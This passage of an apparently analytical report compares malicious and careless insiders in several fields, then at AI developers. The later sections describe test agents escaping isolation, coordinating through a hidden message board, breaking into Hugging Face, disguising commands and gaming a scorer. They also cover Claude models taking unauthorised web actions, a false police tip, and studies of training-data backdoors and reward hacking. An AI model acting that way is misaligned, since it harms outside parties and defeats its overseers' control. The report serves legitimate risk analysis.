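To estimate the risk from accidents, Gryphon multiplied the chance that somebody outside containment catches the virus, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm of a global outbreak. It estimated the chance of an infection outside containment with fault trees, which trace how small failures combine into a large one, and interviewed laboratory staff where published data were lacking. Even with the most contagious influenza viruses, few accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic.

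To assess the risk from malice, Gryphon studied past incidents and listed plausible attacks on a laboratory. Insiders would carry out all the covert ones. They might take out a virus sample or an infected animal, or sabotage a colleague's protective equipment. The only plausible attack by an outsider was a bomb at the edge of the building. NSABB's draft report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016), also concludes that outsiders have little chance of causing harm on their own if the required security works.

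Gryphon then calculated how often a malicious act would have to happen to be as dangerous as all the accidents. Given the historical rate of laboratory infections, it found that someone would have to covertly infect a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years. If laboratories had one accidental infection a year, for instance, one covert infection would be as dangerous as 50 to 200 accidental ones. The first section makes the same comparison between one malicious incident and N careless ones.

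The large ratio comes from the first few days after infection. Laboratory workers have health checks and isolation rules, so doctors have a good chance of catching an infection before it spreads. A member of the public who doesn't know they were exposed has neither. Once an outbreak begins, the virus spreads the same way whether the release was accidental or deliberate. In Gryphon's analysis, then, malice is more dangerous because the attack bypasses the safeguards that can stop an accidental infection from spreading, not because the attacker chooses a worse virus.

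Gryphon concluded that security against malicious acts deserves as much consideration as safety against accidents, given how often covert releases had happened. The frequency is the weakest part of the argument. The board pointed out that the calculation starts with one or ten people already infected, and that there is no way to estimate how likely such an attack is. If the anthrax letters were the only comparable act in 40 years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from once in 7 years to once in 1,600 years. Malice could then be many times more or less dangerous than accidents.

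Estimates of accident risk are also uncertain, because little data exists on how often accidents happen. The board thought that differences of about twofold might fall within the uncertainty of the analysis. Some virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial. If they are right, an unintended release has already killed far more people than any known malicious insider at a laboratory.

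### Stolen uranium and Chernobyl

Nuclear security specialists worry a great deal about malicious insiders, and Bunn (2018) describes insiders as the most dangerous nuclear security problem. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, material had disappeared from bulk stocks without anyone noticing, which also suggests an insider. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from a Russian plant. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb.

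These thefts haven't led to any known nuclear explosion. Insiders have also sabotaged nuclear plants, in one case by detonating explosives on top of a reactor's steel pressure vessel, but Bunn and Sagan think many of these saboteurs wanted to send a message to management, not to release radiation. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened when operators trying to complete a safety test ran the reactor at low power with safety systems disabled. The control rods had a design flaw that briefly sped up the reaction when they were inserted, and the designers hadn't properly warned the operators. About 30 people died within months. A group of United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation, and other estimates are much higher.

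Chernobyl is one accident in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. The thefts have no equivalent denominator, because nobody knows how many insiders had a chance to steal material or how many succeeded unnoticed. The two are also hard to compare because a reactor accident does its damage at once, whereas stolen uranium does nothing until a buyer turns it into a weapon. Thefts could therefore carry the greater risk of a catastrophe even though accidents have caused all the major ones so far. Stolen model weights, like stolen uranium, do no damage until someone uses them.

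Bunn and Sagan also describe a real case in which insiders knew when an alarm was off. At a Russian institute, staff had to pass two radiation monitors when entering or leaving a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays the site turned off the more sensitive monitor because radiation released by the building next door kept setting it off. Every insider knew this, so one planning a theft would have chosen a Thursday.

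Carelessness had made theft easier but had not caused one. Bunn and Sagan quote an American security expert who thinks that the threat from careless insiders "exceeds the threat from malicious insiders", partly because careless staff often help outsiders without meaning to. This is an expert's opinion, unsupported by any count of cases. Any thief whom the institute's careless staff helped would have had to know about Thursdays, and so would most likely have been another insider.

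### A rogue trader and two bad software releases

In finance the largest deliberate loss is easy to find, and the largest mistake depends on what counts as one. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up unauthorised bets of about €50 billion on European share prices and hidden them behind fictitious trades. Closing the bets cost the bank €4.9 billion. Two well-known software mistakes offer a comparison:

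| Case | Cause | Estimated loss | Time until somebody stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Société Générale, 2008 | Unauthorised trades that a trader concealed | €4.9 billion (about $7 billion) | More than a year |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A new program missing from one of eight servers | More than $460 million | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update to security software | About $5.4 billion, for the largest US companies alone | 78 minutes |

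At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, where a disused program started running again and sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost about $10 million a minute. CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, Microsoft estimated, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand, which took days. An insurance analyst estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Almost none of that loss fell on CrowdStrike itself, so a survey like Ponemon's would have missed most of it.

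Both mistakes did their damage quickly and visibly. Kerviel's loss could grow so large only because nobody stopped it, which fits the earlier argument that concealment makes extreme losses more likely when an insider is malicious. But he stayed hidden partly because staff failed to follow up properly on more than 70 alerts about his trading, according to the bank's internal investigation.

Kerviel hoped to make the bank large profits that would make him look brilliant. Ivins, if Bunn and Sagan are right about him, didn't want to kill anyone. A malicious insider who causes a disaster may therefore have intended only to break the rules, and the size of the harm can surprise that person as much as it would surprise a careless one. The Germanwings copilot, by contrast, intended the disaster. Vetting for people who want a catastrophe would have missed Kerviel.

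The comparison also depends on which mistake is chosen. Knight's loss was about a fifteenth of Société Générale's. But in 2007 Morgan Stanley lost roughly $9 billion, mostly on one trading desk's mortgage bets, without anyone forging a trade. If a reckless but authorised bet counts as negligence, then negligence caused the largest loss in finance too. In bank data, the average internal fraud costs only modestly more than the average processing error, which is consistent with either choice.

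### Jack Teixeira and the supervisors who didn't report him

Many of these cases involve both deliberate acts and lapses, but investigators rarely record the lapses in detail. An exception is the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Teixeira posted classified US documents, some of them about the war in Ukraine, to a chat group on Discord. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed he had begun posting typed-out classified text as early as February 2022 and photographs of documents around January 2023. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

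Members of his unit had noticed him on four occasions:

- In July or August 2022, a colleague saw him reading intelligence material that his job didn't require. His supervisor learned of it but wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. The unit told him to shred it, and nobody checked whether he did or what it contained.
- On 25 October, at a briefing, he tried to answer questions with what seemed to be top-secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
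- On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him reading intelligence material again. Security officials received a much milder account of the problem, without the memos that his unit had written.

The Inspector General found that three people in his chain of supervision understood their duty to report him and deliberately didn't, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". A report from any of them might have shortened the leak by several months. It couldn't have prevented the leak altogether, because the first sighting came five or six months after the FBI thinks he began. But the first three sightings all came before he is thought to have begun photographing documents, so an early report would probably have prevented the photographing.

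By the definitions used here, Teixeira was a malicious insider and the three supervisors were negligent ones, because they broke a rule on purpose but did not want secrets published. In the earlier model of growing harm, a lower rate of discovery makes the tail heavier. Teixeira did little to lower that rate himself, since he read intelligence in front of colleagues and showed off what he knew at a briefing, but his colleagues did lower it. Negligence can therefore make a malicious act more harmful even when it doesn't cause the act. A breach database would probably record the whole case as misuse.

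Other weaknesses were not deliberate. Night shifts had little supervision, and printing was not monitored. The unit had encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. Teixeira's background check had turned up negative information that didn't disqualify him, but the unit never received the details. CBS News reports that the Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty.

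### What famous cases can and can't support

Putting the worst known cases side by side gives this comparison:

| Field | Worst deliberate act by an insider | Worst unintended event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | 239 dead (Malaysia Airlines 370, probably deliberate) | 583 dead (Tenerife) |
| Anthrax | 5 dead (letters, if an insider sent them) | At least 66 dead (Sverdlovsk) |
| Nuclear | No known deaths from stolen weapons material | About 30 dead within months, perhaps thousands later (Chernobyl) |
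| Trading | About $7 billion (Société Générale) | More than $460 million (Knight Capital) |

The worst event on record was an error in three of the four fields. Errors would probably hold most of the records even if they were no more severe than deliberate acts, because they are more common. If errors were ten times as common and equally severe, for example, the worst event would be an error ten times out of eleven, so frequency alone could roughly account for three records out of four. Deliberate acts appear more severe in aviation, the only field with a count of events to average over, where the average deliberate crash killed several times as many people as the average accident.

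A more promising pattern is how the harm spreads. The software mistakes did enormous damage because one system copied a small fault to many places at once. At Sverdlovsk the wind carried spores to people in its path, and at Chernobyl the reactor's physics turned a bad decision into an explosion. In each case the harm grew or spread without anyone directing it. When that happens, intent adds little, so the more frequent cause, usually error, will tend to produce the worst events. Malicious insiders matter more when someone has to hide a growing loss or carry material past guards, because mistakes alone seldom cause great harm in those cases.

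Malicious actors can exploit the same multipliers, however. In 2017, attackers whom the US government identified as Russian military hackers hid the destructive NotPetya software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, nearly twice the estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. The attackers were outsiders, but an employee with control of the updates could have done the same. Errors may therefore be the leading cause of software disasters only because few people with access to such systems have wanted to cause one.

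The choice of cases could also have created the pattern. People remember the faulty update that caused chaos and forget the thousands caught in testing. Outsiders rarely hear about failed plots either, and organisations have more reason to keep those quiet. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear plants routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, while nothing comparable exists for security incidents. This makes accidents easier to find. But governments hide accidents as well, and outside scientists did not establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk until the 1990s.

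A systematic list of incidents prevents an analyst from picking only the two or three cases that suit an argument. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents in which people were exposed to a highly infectious pathogen, by accident or on purpose. It can't include releases that nobody noticed, and 71 incidents over 42 years is a small sample for estimating the tail risk of either accidental or deliberate exposures.

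A single rare event could also reverse these comparisons. If the insiders who tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of uranium in 1998 had succeeded, and a buyer had used it in a city, malice would have caused a far worse nuclear disaster than any reactor accident could.

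## What betrayals and mistakes have done at AI developers

AI developers have accused insiders of theft, sabotage and spying, and mistakes by their staff have caused trouble well outside the companies. No known incident has killed anyone or cost close to $1 billion. But the people involved had the kinds of internal access described in the first section, so these cases are more relevant here than those involving airliners or banks.

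### Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the computing systems Google uses to train its AI models but did not include model weights. While at Google, Ding also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

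Ding used an engineer's ordinary access. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted text into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. It also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google questioned him in early December 2023 about a different upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. That month he downloaded the stolen pages to his own computer. Google found the original copying around the end of the year, about 19 months after it began, and only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan.

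In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The espionage verdict no longer stands. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of those charges and upheld the seven theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which was not enough to prove that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. (Miller gives his fine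 as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000.)

The restitution is about 0.02% of $1 billion. It's a poor measure of the danger because it usually covers what a victim can prove it lost, not what a rival could do with the files. The State Department treated the theft more seriously than the judge did. In October it sanctioned Zhisuan and four related investment entities under a law aimed at "significant theft" of trade secrets. Nobody has shown that anyone built a supercomputer from the files.

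### A training run at ByteDance and a meeting room at OpenAI

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

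According to accounts that circulated, the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated computing power and used his access to a shared cluster to disrupt colleagues' work for around two months. If so, he resembles the disgruntled saboteurs in the Software Engineering Institute's court cases. He would also have been fairly easy to notice, since people look for a cause when training runs keep failing.

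The OpenAI case is newer and no court has tried it. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he plugged a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026. OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. Authorities arrested him on 9 October and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

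Alfozan is presumed innocent, and no plea had been reported as of mid-October, according to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. In the latest reported step, a court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The published material contains no alleged motive and no accusation that a foreign government directed him.

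If the allegation is true, he misused his access to the building, not to the models. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and no public evidence shows what it captured. A recording of executives talking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, though it could help someone plan a theft that might cause one.

### Grok, changed on purpose and by accident

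Elon Musk's company xAI had two failures with its chatbot Grok within two months, one deliberate and one not. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's standing instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person or give a motive.

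On the night of 7 July, a routine code update brought outdated instructions for Grok back into use. Among other things, they told it not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok started repeating extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours.

The two incidents involved the same access and audience and were detected about equally fast, and the mistake did at least as much harm as the deliberate change. This fits the previous section's suggestion that intent adds little when a system spreads the damage by itself, since one edit changes the bot for everyone who uses it. However, the May edit was clumsy. Grok raised the subject even when people asked about baseball, which made the change obvious. A careful insider who wanted to influence users would have made a change that showed only in relevant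 answers, which public ridicule would not have exposed so quickly.

Intent was also hard to determine. In February 2025 an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of the company's founders said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. That would be negligence under this report's definitions, though from the outside it looks much like the May incident. Nobody outside xAI has checked any of these explanations, and a company may prefer to blame an unnamed employee or old code.

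### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began as a safety test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release, and switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each copy of a model ran on an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, as an agent that could take actions such as running code.

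But the agents could reach a shared internal server that supplied software packages. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks used the server to leave each other messages, and then used previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Once online, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

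OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe what staff knew and did:

- **Late May.** During earlier training runs, agents had already begun to exchange messages through the server and had reached the internet. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
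- **5 July.** The server had failed the night before under the agents' traffic. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had found. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.
- **7 July.** Testing resumed on a rebuilt server. Agents were online again within about a day and soon had a new message board.
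- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **17 July.** Hugging Face had announced the day before that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July.** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents. They made the connection with Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

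An internal team had seen the main warning signs about eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening, and incident responders had found the message board ten days before the restart. The fix on 5 July wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. Staff repaired the flaw they had found and restarted the same test with agents that had learned during training to look for other flaws.

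### The damage and its limits

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also placed some private data in public datasets. Elsewhere, they broke into one customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used another organisation's user account to store stolen credentials. By 19 July they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

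OpenAI reports that its customer data and products were unaffected, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI says the agents altered one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed a code change, but nobody merged or released the change. The agents also planted a doctored file on OpenAI's package server, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had run it.

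Neither company has said how much the incident cost. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. OpenAI paused some of its training, and by late August its largest planned run was still on hold. That delay may be the largest cost, though a survey like Ponemon's would include it only if OpenAI took part.

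The damage might have been worse if the attack had lasted longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. A large share of them stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators thought OpenAI had probably shut down those tests without realising what the agents were doing.

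### How careless the staff were

OpenAI's staff had some excuses. They had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the flaws the agents used were unknown even to the server's maker. The output of a tool that detects hacking is also hard to interpret during a test that asks models to hack, which may be why the on-call staff let the June run continue. After the 5 July incident, responders closed the hole within a day and reported it to the maker.

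Other failures are harder to excuse. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that agents compromised systems over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

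OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote "could have". The company's new rules specify when staff must raise the alarm, which teams are responsible for acting on it, and who can halt or restart a test. Staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

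Nobody outside the company has tested this account of the human side. OpenAI limited the outside investigation almost entirely to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and METR's report lists OpenAI's response and plans as out of scope. Kahn adds that OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. The public record doesn't identify the team that saw the signs in May or explain why its observation went no further. Perhaps nobody thought it important, no rule required a report, or somebody knew the rule and didn't bother. In Jack Teixeira's case, an inspector general interviewed his supervisors and established that they had chosen not to report him. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own process.

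### How to class an incident when an AI system chose the harm

Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, so if only people count as insiders, the incident belongs under negligence. But the agents broke in deliberately. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the agents went ahead anyway, while others recognised the same problem and refused to take part. A contractor who wrote that and then broke into another company would be a malicious insider, even if the aim was only to pass a test.

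The agents also had the three features that, in the earlier section on theory, might give malice a heavier tail than error. They chose Hugging Face as a target because they inferred that it might hold material about the test. They returned soon after staff had shut them out, and they tried to hide what they had done. METR found at least one disguised command in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, all on a small scale. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, but a record that fools a scorer could also mislead people.

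Security specialists disagree about whether AI systems themselves count as insiders. Either way, the incident can be classified like the earlier disasters that needed two causes. It would probably not have happened if staff had understood the message board before restarting the tests, and it would not have happened if the agents had kept to their tasks. It therefore belongs under both staff negligence and model misbehaviour, but not under human malice.

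OpenAI trained the agents, whereas a company that leaves a folder open does not create the spy who finds it. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded the agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them. Both causes were therefore partly the developer's own doing, so if a database allows only one label, negligence fits better than malice.

Some of the staff's errors would look the same if they had been deliberate. Someone who wanted agents to escape could say that a run didn't need to be stopped, or leave a monitor off, and then claim it was a mistake. There is no sign that anyone did this here. But a developer that treats such incidents as negligence without asking who made each decision would be unlikely to catch someone who acted deliberately.

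How an incident is labelled can also determine whether the public hears about it. In a separate episode, which OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", its agents used a German software developers' wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. An administrator was already deleting the pages in June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

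OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it within a day or so of discovering its role. It treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued aims their developer didn't intend, and confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks. OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing such cases.

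### Claude on real websites

Anthropic has reported similar behaviour with less damage. Kahn describes several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which Claude took unauthorised actions on computer systems during cybersecurity assessments. One of the most serious happened while outside evaluators were testing the company's Mythos model. Anthropic paused its high-risk tests and some of its training.

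In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (2026).

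These cases also had two causes, since somebody connected a model to the live internet and the model then did something nobody had asked for. Staff may have contributed less than in the OpenAI case. Giving a model internet access for a test is a normal decision, and it is hard to call staff careless the first time a model surprises them this way. They are easier to blame if it happens again, so developers will have less excuse after 2026.

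### The cases side by side

The table adds the failure described in the first section, in which a wrong software setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors.

| Case | Human intent | Time to detection | Harm shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Malicious | About 19 months | More than 2,000 pages copied; nearly $190,000 in restitution |
| Intern, ByteDance, 2024 | Malicious (alleged) | About two months, by unofficial accounts | Disrupted research; ByteDance sued for about $1.1 million |
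| Grok, May 2025 | Deliberate; motive unknown | Hours | Unwanted political replies |
| Recorder, OpenAI, 2026 | Malicious (alleged) | About two days | None made public |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unintended | Less than a day | Antisemitic and extremist posts |
| Contractor filters, Anthropic, 2025–26 | Unintended | Up to 11 months | No clearly concerning misuse found |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI, 2026 | Unintended; agents chose the acts | About eight weeks from the first signs, eight days from the break-in | 41 servers and private data compromised; training delayed |
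| German wiki, OpenAI, 2026 | Unintended; agents chose the acts | Not public; staff reportedly knew for weeks before disclosure | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| Claude on websites, Anthropic, 2026 | Unintended; agents chose the acts | About two months for the false tip | Minimal, according to Anthropic |

The thief who hid what he was doing took the longest to detect, which fits the argument about concealment. But the filter failure lasted up to 11 months without anyone hiding it. The incidents that ended quickly were mostly ones that other people could see or come across, such as a chatbot's public replies or a device behind a television. Visibility seems to have affected how long incidents lasted at least as much as intent did.

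The worst harm in the table came from an unintended incident, which was also the case that most resembles what SB 53 describes. The Act's definition requires both certain behavior by a model and a certain scale of harm. The Hugging Face agents met the first requirement by carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control, but the harm was too small to meet the second. None of the four deliberate acts involved a model behaving in this way. The argument that malice drives the risk therefore still depends on acts that no insider at an AI developer is known to have committed, such as selling a frontier model's weights to someone who then uses them in an attack.

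But we can't conclude from the table that mistakes are the greater danger, because it has only four deliberate cases and five unintended ones. Even if these were a random sample, which they aren't, the true share of deliberate acts could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Small changes in what counts as a case would also alter the ratio a great deal. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report in which four developers took part documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Counting those as unintended by people would raise N, the number of careless incidents for each malicious one, from about one to about 12.

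OpenAI has also told dozens of outside organisations that its models' misbehaviour may have affected them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). These notices could be counted as one incident or as dozens.

The two kinds of case also become public in different ways. Companies have searched their logs for agents that misbehaved, and outsiders can sometimes find the traces, as they did on the wiki. Thefts usually become public through a prosecution or a lawsuit, which requires the company to catch somebody first. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a successful theft of model weights could be missing from this table because nobody has noticed it.

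The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, a few developers that have each had models this capable for a year or two could have a clean record even if the yearly risk at each were well above 10 per cent.

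## Experiments on planted and accidental faults in AI models

No known case at an AI developer involved an insider who secretly altered a model's training to make it dangerous. The programmer in the first section, who slips corrupted examples into the training data, is hypothetical. But researchers have deliberately planted faults in models in experiments, and have reproduced faults that a careless developer might cause. These experiments bear on whether a training mistake can change a model as much as sabotage can.

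A developer trains a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection, much of it copied from the public internet. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples.

### Hidden triggers from 250 documents

A backdoor is a planted fault that leaves a model behaving normally until it meets a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which could mean millions of documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks) and the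 Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The result depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

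The pretraining result covers only gibberish output, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes that more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code, have proved harder to plant, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models. The team also didn't test whether its triggers would still work after realistic post-training.

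The attacker in this study is an outsider who posts documents online and hopes a developer collects them. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting material into the training data, rather than writing enough of it. An insider who manages the data already has that access.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and took their models through every stage of training. They built agents of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that run commands on a computer, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text and keeping the post-training data clean. The trigger was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. Counting any success in 32 attempts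 makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a success rate of only 8 per cent on a single attempt could produce the 92.7 per cent figure.

This attack also needed far more documents than the gibberish attack did, since the 0.1 per cent came to roughly 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. An outsider would struggle to place half a million documents in a developer's data, but a member of the data team might not.

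### Insecure code and bad behaviour elsewhere

In February 2025 researchers reported that a narrow flaw in training data can spread to the rest of a model's behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans and advising a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. On a set of eight questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

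The researchers compared these models with three control groups. They trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. Based on the third group's results, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

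A later experiment weakens that conclusion a little. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing.

Other teams have produced the effect, at rates of up to 40 per cent, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced it but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell sharply when only the format of the examples changed, from advice to code or the reverse. The effect therefore seems real but inconsistent, and a developer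 who finds flawed data in a training set can't easily predict how it affected the model.

### Models that learned to cheat

The researchers used insecure code deliberately to imitate an accident. A more realistic accident happens in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards good results. If the grader has a loophole, such as a coding test that the model can pass without solving the problem, training rewards cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

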